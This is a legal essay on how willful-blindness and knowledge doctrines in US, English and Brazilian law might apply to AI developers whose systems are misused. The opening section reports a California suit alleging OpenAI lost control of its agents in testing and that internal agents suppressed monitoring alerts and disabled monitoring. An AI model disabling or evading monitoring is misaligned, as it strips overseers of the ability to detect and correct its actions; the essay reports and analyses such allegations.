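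The choice could still affect how much OpenAI pays. Under the unfair competition law, judges consider how willful the misconduct was when setting civil penalties. Knowledge can matter in nuisance cases as well. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

Other phrases in the complaint sound more like allegations of intent than they are. The state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, but knowing that it was developing the models matters less than whether it knew the safeguards were inadequate. The state partly alleges the latter, claiming that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. It then calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence.

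The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while it trains and experiments with models. Testers often want to see what a model can do without its safeguards, so the reason may be innocent. Even if it isn't, deliberately leaving out a safeguard doesn't show that anyone expected this attack or avoided learning about it. Teixeira and Marques criticised courts for making the same inference in money-laundering cases.

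Some public evidence suggests that OpenAI missed the attack itself. Reuters reported that OpenAI didn't notice it until well after the threat was contained, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But OpenAI may not have missed the earlier signs. A public interest law nonprofit has also sued, making the stronger allegation that OpenAI *knew* its agents were running amok, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much this proves depends on when staff learned of each incident, because incidents discovered after July couldn't have served as warnings.

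California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Boone also mentions an allegation that the older cases did not involve. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents that employees were supposed to be watching had hidden the signs before the July attack, employees could have missed them without being careless at the time or avoiding anything. A court would then have to look at the earlier decision to give the agents the means to disable monitoring, and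 ask what OpenAI's staff knew about the agents when they made it.

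## What must the developer have thought highly probable?

Before finding a developer willfully blind, a court has to decide which fact the developer thought highly probable. A company with millions of users can be nearly certain that somebody is using its system to commit a crime, yet have no reason to suspect any particular user. American courts call awareness of the overall problem general knowledge, and awareness of a particular instance specific knowledge. If general knowledge is enough, almost every large developer meets the high-probability requirement because of its size, and its liability would depend on whether it deliberately avoided looking.

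### Certain about somebody, suspicious of nobody

Suppose that one request in a million to an AI system is criminal, and that each request is independent of the others. (All the figures in this part and the next are invented.) The chance that a given request is innocent is 1 − 0.000001, or 0.999999. The chance that ten million requests are all innocent is that number multiplied by itself ten million times, which is about 0.000045. The chance that at least one is criminal is therefore

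1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

On average there would be ten criminal requests, so the developer could be almost certain that someone was committing a crime with its system. But if it picked one request at random, it should be 99.9999% sure that the request was innocent.

Under the *Model Penal Code*'s rule, the developer would count as knowing that the first statement is true, because it is aware of a high probability that it is. The developer actually believes that the second statement is false, so the Code's exception for that belief would protect it.

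One objection is that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because it doesn't know which customer is the criminal. Criminals often don't know whom they will harm. A man who throws a bomb into a crowd knows that he will kill people, and it is no defense that he didn't know which ones.

Unlike the bomber, who has no innocent reason to throw the bomb, the developer provides a lawful service to nearly everyone. It may still have been reckless or negligent in deciding how hard to look for misuse, but there is good reason to doubt that it knowingly helped each of the ten criminals.

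### What one flag proves

Most developers can use software to flag suspicious activity, so they don't have to treat all their users alike. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, and one in 10,000 is misusing the system. The developer's detector catches 95% of misuse but wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent requests. The developer checks one request from each account, then a second from each account that was flagged.

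Of the million accounts, 100 are misusing the system and 999,900 are innocent. The detector flags 95 of the 100. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900, which is about 5,000. So only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged accounts, or about 2%, are misusing the system. The detector is quite accurate, but innocent accounts are so much more common that its false flags far outnumber its correct ones.

A second flag makes guilt much more likely if it is independent of the first, meaning that an innocent account flagged once is no more likely than any other innocent account to be flagged again. The detector then flags 95% of the 95 guilty accounts again, or about 90, and 0.5% of the 5,000 innocent ones, or 25. About 78% of the 115 accounts flagged twice are guilty.

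| Accounts | Guilty | Innocent | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged once | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Flagged twice, flags independent | about 90 | about 25 | about 78% |
| Flagged twice, half of the innocent accounts flagged again | about 90 | about 2,500 | about 3.5% |

In practice, flags are rarely independent, because whatever caused one false flag will probably cause another. A crime novelist who asks how to launder money will ask similar questions later. If half of the innocent accounts with one flag get a second, two flags mean only a 3.5% chance of misuse, as the last row shows. In this example, the chance falls below 50% once more than about 1.8% of those innocent accounts get a second flag. A second warning is much stronger evidence if it comes from a different source, such as a bank that has traced a call.

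The number of requests matters too, because an innocent customer who makes 400 can expect two flags by chance. A rule that treated any account with two flags as probably criminal would therefore catch many of the developer's most active customers.

But one flag can be strong evidence if the account already belongs to a risky group. If two of the voice-copying company's fifty busiest accounts belonged to fraudsters, the same detector would flag an average of 1.9 of those two and 0.24 of the other 48. A flagged account in that group would then be about 89% likely to belong to a fraudster.

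Willful blindness depends on what people at the company actually believed, not on the result of the calculation. An employee who knows that the detector catches 95% of misuse may wrongly think that a flagged customer is 95% likely to be guilty. Under *Global-Tech*, her mistake could count against her if the customer was in fact a criminal. A colleague who understood the numbers could truthfully say that she thought the customer was probably innocent. The company's records of how often its flags had proved correct would help a court decide whether to believe her.

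### Fake Tiffany silver

American courts have faced this problem with online marketplaces. The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay in 2004 because people were selling counterfeit Tiffany silver on eBay's site, which carried about 100 million listings at any time. Tiffany surveyed the silver on offer by buying some of it, and found that 73.1% of its purchases in 2004 and 75.5% in 2005 were fake. The trial judge thought the surveys were flawed, but accepted that a significant portion of the silver was counterfeit and that eBay knew about the counterfeiting in general.

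The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, nevertheless ruled for eBay on this claim in 2010. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, a company is liable for contributing to trademark infringement if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. This is a lower standard than actual knowledge, but the court still required "contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing". Tiffany's letters and surveys had not identified particular sellers, and when Tiffany did report a listing, eBay removed it within a day.

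*Tiffany* shows that how much a company must know is separate from what it must know about. A court can accept constructive knowledge and still require that it concern a particular seller.

The surveys also show that specific knowledge requires more than a high probability. If an eBay manager had believed Tiffany's figures, she would have thought that any given piece of Tiffany silver on the site was about 75% likely to be fake. That is a high probability by most standards, but she still would not have known which listings to remove. Removing them all would also have stopped the lawful resale of genuine Tiffany silver. eBay claimed that stopping this resale was one of Tiffany's aims, and the trial judge saw some basis for the claim.

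The Second Circuit then made an exception that could matter a great deal to AI developers. A company that has "reason to suspect that users of its service are infringing" may not shield itself from learning about the particular transactions. In *eBay Mostly Beats Tiffany in the Second Circuit*, Goldman calls this standard "new and troublesome" and asks what would give a company reason to suspect. As the court words it, a general suspicion is enough if the company then avoids learning about specific transactions. On this reading, eBay had reason to suspect infringement but escaped liability because it had not avoided learning more. It spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety, and its fraud software used about 90 keywords to find fake Tiffany goods.

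According to Stanford CIS (2008), an internet law centre, the trial judge had warned that a broader definition of willful blindness would turn the test into one of general knowledge. K&L Gates' *Manufacturers Must Not be Blind to Their Rights Against Counterfeiters* describes a later case, *Omega v. 375 Canal*, about counterfeit goods on Canal Street in New York. The Second Circuit reaffirmed the willful blindness standard and held that a landlord could be liable without knowing which vendor was selling the fakes.

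*Global-Tech*, decided a year after *Tiffany*, raised the requirement from suspicion to belief in a high probability. But the case involved one patent and one copied fryer, so the Supreme Court didn't have to decide whether it would be enough to believe it highly probable that somebody is breaking the law.

*Tiffany* fits AI services imperfectly. Anyone can browse eBay's listings, so Tiffany could find suspicious ones and report them. The father in the voice-copying case couldn't see what the company's customers were typing or whose voices they were copying. If the law requires specific knowledge and only the developer can see the specifics, outsiders will struggle to give the developer that knowledge.

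### Beer commercials and a space shuttle

The Second Circuit considered the issue again two years later in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), which arose from lawsuits by the media company Viacom and others over about 79,000 video clips. A copyright statute protects websites that store users' material, but a website can lose this protection if it knows that material is infringing, or is aware of facts that make this apparent, and doesn't promptly remove it. The court held that the knowledge or awareness must concern specific infringements, reasoning that a company can't promptly remove material unless it knows which material to remove.

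YouTube's own employees had estimated that 75–80% of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material, though some of it may have been there with permission. An adviser to Google, which bought YouTube in 2006, had allegedly estimated that more than 60% of YouTube's content was "premium" copyrighted material, and that only 10% of this was authorised. If so, more than half of the site's content was there without permission. The court held that such estimates were not enough by themselves to show that YouTube knew about any particular infringement.

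YouTube's founders had discussed particular clips in emails. When one of them wanted to remove some Budweiser commercials, another asked to leave them up for "another week or two". A third wrote of a CNN clip of the space shuttle, "we can remove it once we're bigger and better known". The Second Circuit thought a jury could find specific knowledge in messages like these, so it sent the case back to the trial court, which still had to check whether the clips in the emails were among the ones in the lawsuit. In 2013 the trial court ruled for YouTube, finding neither specific knowledge nor willful blindness, according to Midpage's *Viacom International Inc. v. YouTube*.

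On appeal, the Second Circuit also limited the use of willful blindness. It held that a copyright owner can use the doctrine to prove that a website knew about specific infringements. But under the statute, a website doesn't have to monitor its users to keep its protection, so general awareness of infringement can't create a duty to search for it. This protection, like the European exemption for hosting companies, fits AI developers badly.

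### A fire on a banana ship

English law uses the phrase "blind-eye knowledge" for the same idea. The case note *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* quotes Lord Scott, who compared it to Admiral Nelson putting his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there.

The case concerned the *Star Sea*, a cargo ship that left Nicaragua in May 1990. Two days later an engineer's torch started a fire in the engine room. The master waited about two and a half hours to use the carbon dioxide system, which then failed to put the fire out, partly because of defective dampers. The insurers refused to pay for the loss. They argued that the owners had sent the ship to sea after turning a blind eye to two defects, the dampers and the master's ignorance of the fire-fighting system.

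In *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), the insurers lost in the House of Lords even though the shipowners had some warning that fire was a danger. The insurers had relied on fires on two other ships in the fleet, according to Casemine's summary of the case. Lord Clyde held that a person has blind-eye knowledge only if he suspects the truth, doesn't want to know it and refuses to investigate. The trial judge had not found that anyone responsible for the ship suspected the master of incompetence, let alone in "the particular respect which mattered", or suspected a problem with the dampers. Lord Scott required a firm suspicion targeted on specific facts.

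The English test requires less certainty than *Global-Tech*, since the owners only had to suspect the defects, but they had to suspect those particular defects. A developer in a similar position might know that criminals have misused two of its other products. That would be a reason to check the new product carefully, and ignoring it might be negligent, but the developer would not yet suspect any particular misuse of the new product.

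"Targeted" doesn't mean the defendant must know the details. Passfield and Chambay (2026) explain in *Carrying On and Helping Out* that an outsider can be liable for taking part in a company's fraudulent trading without knowing how the fraud works. Someone who helps hide what is happening takes the risk that he is part of a fraud he doesn't fully understand.

A recent English case tested whether suspicion of a whole group of customers could be enough. Criminals had used accounts at First Curaçao International Bank for a tax fraud involving cross-border trade in phones and computer parts. The claimants argued that the bank's owner, John Deuss, knew this trade was rife with fraud, or had shut his eyes to it, and saw a business opportunity when other banks pulled out. Macfarlanes' *Proving dishonesty in accessory liability claims* reports that the High Court dismissed the claim in 2025. The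 court was not satisfied that Deuss clearly suspected "the vast majority" of prospective customers in the trade of being fraudsters. He believed many honest traders needed a bank, and he had ordered an analysis of existing accounts when he learned of the risk.

The claimants had called no expert to show that most of the traders were dishonest. The court's focus on "the vast majority" suggests that it might have taken suspicion of a group seriously if nearly everyone in it was a criminal. The American courts were less receptive to this argument in *Tiffany* and *Viacom*. The English approach makes more sense for a crime of knowingly helping, because someone who thinks nine out of ten customers are fraudsters also thinks the next one probably is.

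### Not knowing which crime

The Brazilian Mensalão case seems at first to support a general standard. Lucchesi notes that Justice Weber held that the politicians didn't need to know specifically where the money came from, as long as they knew its source was criminal.

But each politician knew which money was suspicious, because it was in the suitcase in front of him. He didn't know which crime had produced it. An AI developer usually knows which crimes people commit with systems like its own, but not which of its customers are committing them. The Mensalão reasoning would help to convict a manager who is sure that a particular account belongs to a criminal but can't tell whether the crime is fraud or blackmail. It wouldn't support convicting one who knows only that some of her 200,000 customers are fraudsters.

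Even the first manager might avoid liability under a different statute. Brazil's laundering law covers money from any crime, but American drug laws are narrower. Midpage's *United States v. Burgos* cites a 2010 appeals decision, *Pérez-Meléndez*, for the rule that a willfully blind courier must be aware that he is carrying a controlled substance, not just something illegal. Similarly, a statute against knowingly assisting fraud should require awareness of fraud, while one against knowingly assisting any crime would not.

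### A user, a pattern or a capability

A court or legislature could require a developer to have been aware of any of three things.

| What the developer thought highly probable | Who would favour it | Evidence that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular user is committing a crime | Supporters of a high bar for willful blindness | Reports that identify an account; flags that staff have reviewed; messages about whether to close it |
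| People are repeatedly misusing the system in a particular way | Supporters of constructive knowledge or recklessness | Similar complaints from several sources; samples of usage; police or press reports |
| The system can do something dangerous | Supporters of a written duty to test | Red-team reports; internal tests; published tests of similar systems |

When the charge is knowingly helping someone to commit a crime, the natural requirement is that the developer thought it highly probable that **a particular user** was committing one, because the developer helps one customer at a time. The developer doesn't need to know who the user is. A manager who thinks that account 4417 belongs to a fraudster knows enough to suspend it.

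The question is harder for small groups of accounts. Suppose the voice-copying manager thinks each of her fifty busiest accounts has a 4% chance of belonging to a fraudster. If she treats the accounts as independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. A prosecutor would say that she thought it highly probable that she was helping a fraudster, and that she could have found him in an afternoon. Her lawyer would reply that she thought each customer was 96% likely to be honest.

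The lawyer has the better argument under a criminal statute that requires knowing assistance to a particular person. Otherwise the manager could become guilty just by adding accounts to the group, even if she grew no more suspicious of anyone in it. Her refusal to check may still be reckless, and a civil court applying the looser wording in *Tiffany* might well count it against her.

Some developers will never be aware of a particular user, so a rule that requires this awareness would not reach them. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may not see any users. Even a company that runs its own service may see only anonymous accounts that criminals replace every week. The requirement is a fair limit on criminal punishment, but if it were the only rule, many victims would have no remedy.

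**A recurring type of misuse.** Evidence of a pattern typically describes a method without naming a customer, as the banks' letters do in the voice-copying case. Usage monitoring can show whether the company's own service is involved. Staff might sample 200 accounts that copied a voice and then generated a plea for bail money, and find that 150 belonged to fraudsters. Their knowledge of the pattern would then become a belief about each account that fits it, because they would have good reason to think that any other such account was about 75% likely to be fraudulent.

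Passfield and Chambay give an example of how a pattern can affect liability. A consultant introduces British companies to overseas phone suppliers and notices that the British companies keep collapsing after three to six months with huge tax debts. If he goes on introducing newly formed companies, Passfield and Chambay think it is arguable that he is knowingly assisting a fraud, even though he may know nothing about the newest company except that it looks like the others.

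Most patterns of misuse are weaker evidence than this. If only 2% of the accounts that copy voices belong to fraudsters, the company knows of a serious problem but has no reason to think that any given customer is a fraudster. Neither negligence nor recklessness requires that belief, so either could cover a company that saw the pattern and did nothing.

The developer must also have noticed the pattern in time. Passfield and Chambay stress that an outsider must have the relevant knowledge when he takes part in the fraud. A company that discovers a pattern in December didn't know about it in June, although it might be liable for failing to look for it.

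One possible answer is that the system has a **dangerous capability**, which internal tests can establish before anyone has used it. According to Henderson and colleagues, OpenAI's safety team found that early versions of GPT-4 would readily respond to a request for detailed steps to launder money on a particular website without detection. They also describe a hypothetical system for designing cancer drugs that might be able to design a new nerve toxin, even if its training data contained no such toxin.

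Test results like these don't show that any particular user has committed a crime or is likely to. Combined with a large number of users, they come close to showing that someone will, but that is again only general knowledge. If general knowledge were enough to make a developer guilty of knowingly helping criminals, a company that had tested its model and found a dangerous capability could be guilty of helping people it had never suspected, and so could anyone who sells kitchen knives knowing that they can kill. The rule against treating a bare possibility as knowledge is old. *Doctrine of Wilful Blindness* points out that goods for sale could almost always have been stolen at some time, so a buyer isn't willfully blind unless something has put him on enquiry.

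A legislature can avoid the problem by regulating the capability itself. If a statute requires a developer to test whether its model can help with biological weapons and to fix what it finds, the regulator needs the test report, not evidence about users. The case for this is strongest when one misuse could kill thousands of people, because it may be too late by the time the developer suspects a particular user. Willful blindness could still matter if the statute punished developers who knowingly released a model with a prohibited capability. A developer that cancelled the test because it thought its model probably had the capability would be willfully blind to that capability, which is the fact the statute requires it to know.

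## When does a company's failure to look count as deliberate?

Willful blindness also requires deliberate avoidance. This is hard to identify in a company, because companies leave most of their logs unread and most possible tests undone for ordinary reasons. A court has to identify the few omissions that someone chose in order to avoid learning about misuse.

### The landlord who didn't drive past

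Nicholas Janis, a gambler, part-owned a small house in a suburb of Chicago. In 1982 he rented it to a bookmaker he knew, who said it was for a recently divorced friend. For months a gambling ring used the house to take bets by telephone. Prosecutors charged Janis with helping the ring. The trial judge told the jurors they could infer knowledge "from a combination of suspicion and indifference to the truth", and they convicted him.

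In *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered a new trial. The government had pointed out that the house stood just off the road Janis took to work, so he could easily have driven past it. Judge Richard Posner answered that this showed only a lack of curiosity, because Janis "did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him." Janis would have been avoiding the truth if the house had stood on that road and he had changed his route for fear of what he might see.

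Janis may well have known that the house was used for gambling. An aide to the ring's boss often paid the rent, and a fellow gambler had worked out from the rental and a new local phone number that the house was probably taking bets. Posner thought a jury could infer that Janis had worked it out too. But then the only question was whether he knew, and instructing the jury about deliberate avoidance confused the issue. Similarly, an email showing that a manager at an AI developer understood exactly what a customer was doing proves knowledge, and a prosecutor who has it doesn't need to argue willful blindness.

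Posner allowed for purely mental avoidance, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a man who must have believed that some scotch was stolen but resolutely refused to find out for sure. This exception could leave little of the rule, because a man who suppresses his curiosity looks the same from outside as a man who has none.

The Seventh Circuit's later decisions differ on when a failure to ask or look counts as deliberate. In a case reported by Wisconsin Law Journal (2002), two gun sellers had asked no follow-up questions when customers seemed to be buying for other people, and the court thought that was enough to justify the instruction. Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019) describes an exporter who shipped stolen cars in containers that his customers had packed. The court held that, given his years in the business, he had cut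 off his normal curiosity by never looking inside. But in *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), the court reversed the conviction of a man who had moved money for a drug cartel. He had asked no questions about the money, but he had taken no steps to avoid learning the answer.

A change of habit is better evidence. In *U.S. v. Pabey* (Illinois State Bar Association, 2011), city workers had renovated a house for the defendant during city hours. On earlier renovations, he had paid city workers directly for work in their time off. This time he didn't pay them directly, and he avoided looking at the receipts they left for him in an envelope. A departure from routine is much easier to prove than a mental effort to avoid knowing, and companies tend to write their routines down.

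To avoid learning about misuse, somebody at a developer usually has to cancel a test or change a setting, and that leaves a trace. Courts should therefore rarely need to rely on purely mental avoidance in a case against a developer. Brazil's STJ similarly required proof of avoidance before it would blame the accountant's husband.

### Five questions in order

A working test can combine the two requirements of *Global-Tech*, the *Model Penal Code*'s protection for honest belief, and the bad motive that Simons would require. No court uses exactly this combination. The test applies to one person and one fact at a time, such as a manager and the fact that a particular customer is a fraudster.

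1. **Was she actually aware of a high probability of the fact?** If not, her ignorance can't replace intent. She may be reckless if she noticed a smaller but substantial risk, and negligent if she missed one that she should have noticed.
2. **Was a cheap and lawful check available?** If not, she had nothing to avoid. Carrying on regardless may still be reckless.
3. **Did she decide not to run it?** Refusing an offer or switching off an alert is a decision, but forgetting is not. A manager who thinks fraud highly probable and never gets round to checking is usually reckless.
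4. **Was her reason to avoid the answer?** If she had some other reason, such as customers' privacy, she is reckless only if it didn't justify the risk.
5. **Did she sincerely believe that the fact was false?** If so, she isn't willfully blind, however foolish the belief. She may be negligent, or reckless if she realised that she might well be wrong.

Ignorance can substitute for intent only if the answer to each of the first four questions is yes and the answer to the fifth is no. An American court could then treat the manager as having known, and a Brazilian court that accepts the doctrine could find dolo eventual. If the answers indicate recklessness, a Brazilian judge would still have to choose between dolo (intent) and culpa (negligence).

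Answering the first question requires evidence of what this person thought, since it isn't enough that most people would have wondered. Luchtemberg (2023), in *A origem da aplicação da teoria da cegueira deliberada*, describes an American estate agent whose client paid $60,000 in cash toward a house. A witness said that the agent had confided her suspicions about the money. A remark like that is better evidence of what the agent suspected than expert testimony about what agents ought to suspect.

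The second question protects people who couldn't have found out, and it also provides evidence about motive. A manager can have many innocent reasons for refusing a three-month audit, but it is harder to think of one for refusing a check that takes an afternoon. The check must also be lawful, because managers shouldn't face prison for failing to read messages that privacy law forbids them to read.

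The fourth question is the easiest to dispute, since neither the *Model Penal Code* nor *Global-Tech* clearly requires a bad motive. But the idea goes back at least to *Spurr v. United States* (1899), in which a banker had certified cheques for customers who didn't have the money. According to Luchtemberg, the trial judge told the jurors they could convict him if he had refrained from inquiry "for the purpose of avoiding knowledge". They were to acquit him if he had believed in good faith that the account justified the cheques, which is roughly the fifth question.

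Someone can pass the first question and still be saved by the fifth when general evidence points one way and personal contact the other. A manager may accept that most accounts with three fraud warnings belong to criminals, yet have phoned this customer and believed his explanation. If she really did believe it, he deceived her too.

### Encryption that hid the files

Thirteen years after Janis's appeal, Posner had to decide whether a software design choice could be an act of avoidance. John Deep's service, Aimster, let people search one another's computers for music and copy it, and it encrypted everything they exchanged. When record companies sued, Deep argued that he couldn't know which songs his users were copying.

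Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, treated the Aimster file-sharing service's use of encryption as willful blindness. He wrote that its founder, John Deep, used encryption to avoid learning "what surely he strongly suspects to be the case", that his users, perhaps all of them, were infringing copyright. Posner compared Deep to a drug dealer who pretended to be busy under the hood of his car while others handed over the drugs.

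The evidence of suspicion was strong. Aimster's tutorial explained file-sharing using only copyrighted music as examples, including songs that the record companies had already complained about. Its only income came from a club that charged $4.95 a month for easy downloads of the forty songs most popular with its members, which were always under copyright. Deep produced no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully.

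The evidence about Deep's reason for the encryption was thinner. Posner relied on Deep's failure to show that hiding the traffic from Aimster itself "added important value to the service or saved significant cost," which in effect required Deep to justify his design. That may be reasonable in a civil case when the court is only upholding a preliminary injunction, but in a criminal trial the prosecutor would have to prove the reason. Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses* also picks out this part of the ruling and asks why Aimster would choose a design that kept it from seeing the traffic. A company can have a decent reason for such a design, since it can't leak user files that it can't read.

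The trial judge had reached the same result on different grounds. According to Internet Law Treatise's *In Re Aimster Copyright Litig*, he found that Aimster had at least constructive knowledge of the infringement, meaning that Deep should have known about it. On much the same facts, the appeals court found that Deep had taken care not to know. The distinction did not affect the injunction, but it would matter a great deal in a prosecution.

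*Cox* has since undercut the copyright rule behind *Aimster*. Deep might well lose again today, though, because inducing infringement still leads to liability and Posner called the tutorial an "invitation to infringement." The reasoning in *Aimster* about when a design amounts to avoidance remains useful in other areas of law.

### Private designs, short logs and open weights

Posner said that a company isn't liable just because it offers encryption. He called privacy "a social benefit though also a source of social costs." AOL was then testing an encrypted version of its messaging service, which some industries and federal agencies wanted.

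**Private designs.** Some AI services run the model on the customer's own device, or in sealed hardware that the developer's staff can't look into. It helps to ask whether the company would have chosen this design if all its customers had been honest. A company whose service is aimed at hospitals plainly would have, and it can prove this by pointing to its hospital customers. It would be harder to believe a company that reads most conversations and seals off only the accounts its fraud team has asked to see.

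A developer that can't read its users' encrypted content can still check other evidence of misuse, such as complaints from victims and payment records that show who is using stolen cards. Aimster could read the record companies' letters even though it couldn't open its users' files. A developer that ignores a credible letter about a particular account can't use encryption as an excuse for failing to investigate.

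Whether keeping logs only briefly counts as deliberate depends largely on timing, as it did with the voice-copying company and the competitor that never kept recordings. Cutting log retention from thirty days to one in the week after a bank complains is good evidence of avoidance, but a short period set at the outset is not. Keeping records for longer may also be unlawful, because under the European Union's data protection regulation companies must not keep personal data longer than they need it.

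**Open weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. The record companies in *Aimster* argued that a service differs from a product because its provider has a continuing relationship with customers and can watch them. Posner accepted that this ability is relevant but not decisive. Sony, by contrast, lost all control over a video recorder once it sold it. Likewise, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't check on the strangers who download them, so the answer to the second question is normally no for crimes those strangers commit later.

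Releasing a model's weights could still be an act of avoidance in an unusual case. If staff warn that one large customer of a hosted service is almost certainly running a fraud, and the company gives that customer a private copy of the weights so that the warnings will stop, it has taken a deliberate step to avoid confirming the fraud.

### Whose mind counts?

The five questions concern what a person thought, but the defendant is often a company. American federal courts usually hold a company responsible for what its employees do and know in the course of their jobs, a rule called *respondeat superior*. A narrower approach, which Mukherjee and Chang call senior-officer attribution, treats only the intent of high-level officials as the company's. The choice matters at a large developer, where a contractor who reviews flagged conversations may know a great deal that the chief executive never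 learns.

Some American courts have gone further and added employees' knowledge together. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until a grand jury had subpoenaed it.

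The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees." Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction allowed a conviction for negligently running a poor communications network. Judge Hugh Bownes disagreed, writing that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge", so a collective instruction was both proper and necessary.

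Under the ruling, pooled knowledge wasn't enough to convict the bank, because the law punished only willful failures to report. The prosecution also had to prove that an employee had willfully failed to file, or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The prosecution hardly needed pooled knowledge, since a former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to file because McDonough was "a good customer."

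According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, most courts that have considered the doctrine have adopted it, but they use it sparingly. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) likewise finds it only sporadically in the case law. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis shares the bank's worry about firms that were "merely negligent in how they handled information." He also objects that the law applies the same doctrine to every corporation, even though what it means for a corporation to know something varies with its size and industry.

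The bank's complaint is even stronger when the charge is willful blindness. Suppose an analyst at a developer thinks a customer is almost certainly a fraudster. The finance director, who has never heard of this customer, cancels the month's account checks to save money. If their states of mind are combined, the company "thought fraud highly probable" and "decided not to check", yet nobody deliberately avoided learning about the fraud. The company may be answerable for what the analyst knew, but not for willful blindness, which requires the same person, or people acting together, to have both the belief and the reason for not looking.

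Brazilian prosecutors cannot convict a company of fraud by combining what its employees knew, because companies there are criminally liable mainly for environmental offences, under article 225 of the Constitution and Law 9.605 of 1998. The anti-corruption law of 2013 also applies to companies, but its penalties are administrative and civil. If three employees each knew only a part of the fraud that seemed harmless on its own, prosecutors can charge neither the employees nor the company.

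### A score for what a company could find out

AI also changes how easily a company can search its own files. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure corporate knowledge by the speed and reliability of the best search available. For any one method of checking a fact, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + T/T₀) × (1 − E)

Here T is the expected effort of the check, for instance in hours, and T₀ is a reference time that depends on the context. E is the overall chance of error, which combines the chances that the search goes wrong (a), that an AI system misstates what the search found (b) and that the final verification fails (c). If these errors are independent, E = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available method.

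Suppose the engineer who offered to check the voice-copying company's fifty busiest accounts would need four hours to do it. With a reference time of forty hours, the first part of the formula is 1/(1 + 4/40), or about 0.91. If the search goes wrong 5% of the time and the verification 3%, and no AI system writes anything, E is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.08. The score is then about 0.84. With a reference time of four hours it would be only 0.46, so the score depends heavily on the reference time, which somebody has to choose.

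Perrier then matches scores to legal standards. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently good check and got the answer. It has constructive knowledge if such a check was available, whether or not anyone ran it. It is willfully blind if a check was so easy and reliable that its score is close to 1, and there is evidence that the company deliberately chose not to run it or arranged its systems so that nobody would. For negligence, he proposes an index of the important facts a company can find out, on which a badly organised company would score low. He leaves the thresholds to future research. His demonstration uses two imaginary companies and 62 made-up documents.

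A high score therefore can't be used to tell the two kinds of blindness apart, because it appears in both. It measures how easily the company could have learned something, not what anyone there suspected. The engineer's check has the same score for an honest customer's account as for the fraudster's. The score is enough to answer the second of the five questions and helps a little with the fourth.

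In one of Perrier's own examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about transactions that suggest sanctions evasion. A compliance officer could search for them in seconds, but a senior manager tells the team to run no new screens until the next scheduled audit. This looks like willful blindness, mainly because of the warning and the instruction. If there had been neither, and the search had simply never occurred to anyone, the score would be the same even though nobody had avoided looking.

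The distinction will matter more as searching gets easier. Once an AI system can answer almost any question about a company's records in a few seconds, nearly everything in those records will have a high score. It may be fair to expect more of such a company in a negligence claim, but easier searching doesn't make its managers more dishonest.

### When every missed audit becomes blindness

*Responsabilidade penal por atos cometidos por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, a Brazilian conference paper by Mesquita, Carvalho and colleagues, comes close to dropping the distinction. It proposes treating an "algorithm crime" as a company crime and using willful blindness to establish dolo eventual. The paper covers harm that AI systems cause, such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, rather than misuse by customers, but the reasoning would also apply to misuse.

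Their clearest example is a manager who knows that a high-risk system has biases that could do serious harm and deploys it anyway, accepting that risk. That may well be dolo eventual, but it isn't willful blindness, because the manager knows about the biases.

Elsewhere, Mesquita and colleagues use a looser standard. They first describe people who suspect wrongdoing or know that it is highly probable, but then adopt another writer's definition, which requires only awareness that an unlawful result is *possible*. That requirement is easy to meet, since it is common knowledge that an AI system might do harm. They conclude that willful blindness makes it possible to demonstrate dolo eventual from a failure to meet compliance duties. Yet they also say that a developer who skips required bias tests or audits has acted with culpa. The same missed audit could thus be carelessness or intent, depending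 on what the manager knew, which the missed audit doesn't show. Badaró and Bottini complained of the same confusion in laundering cases.

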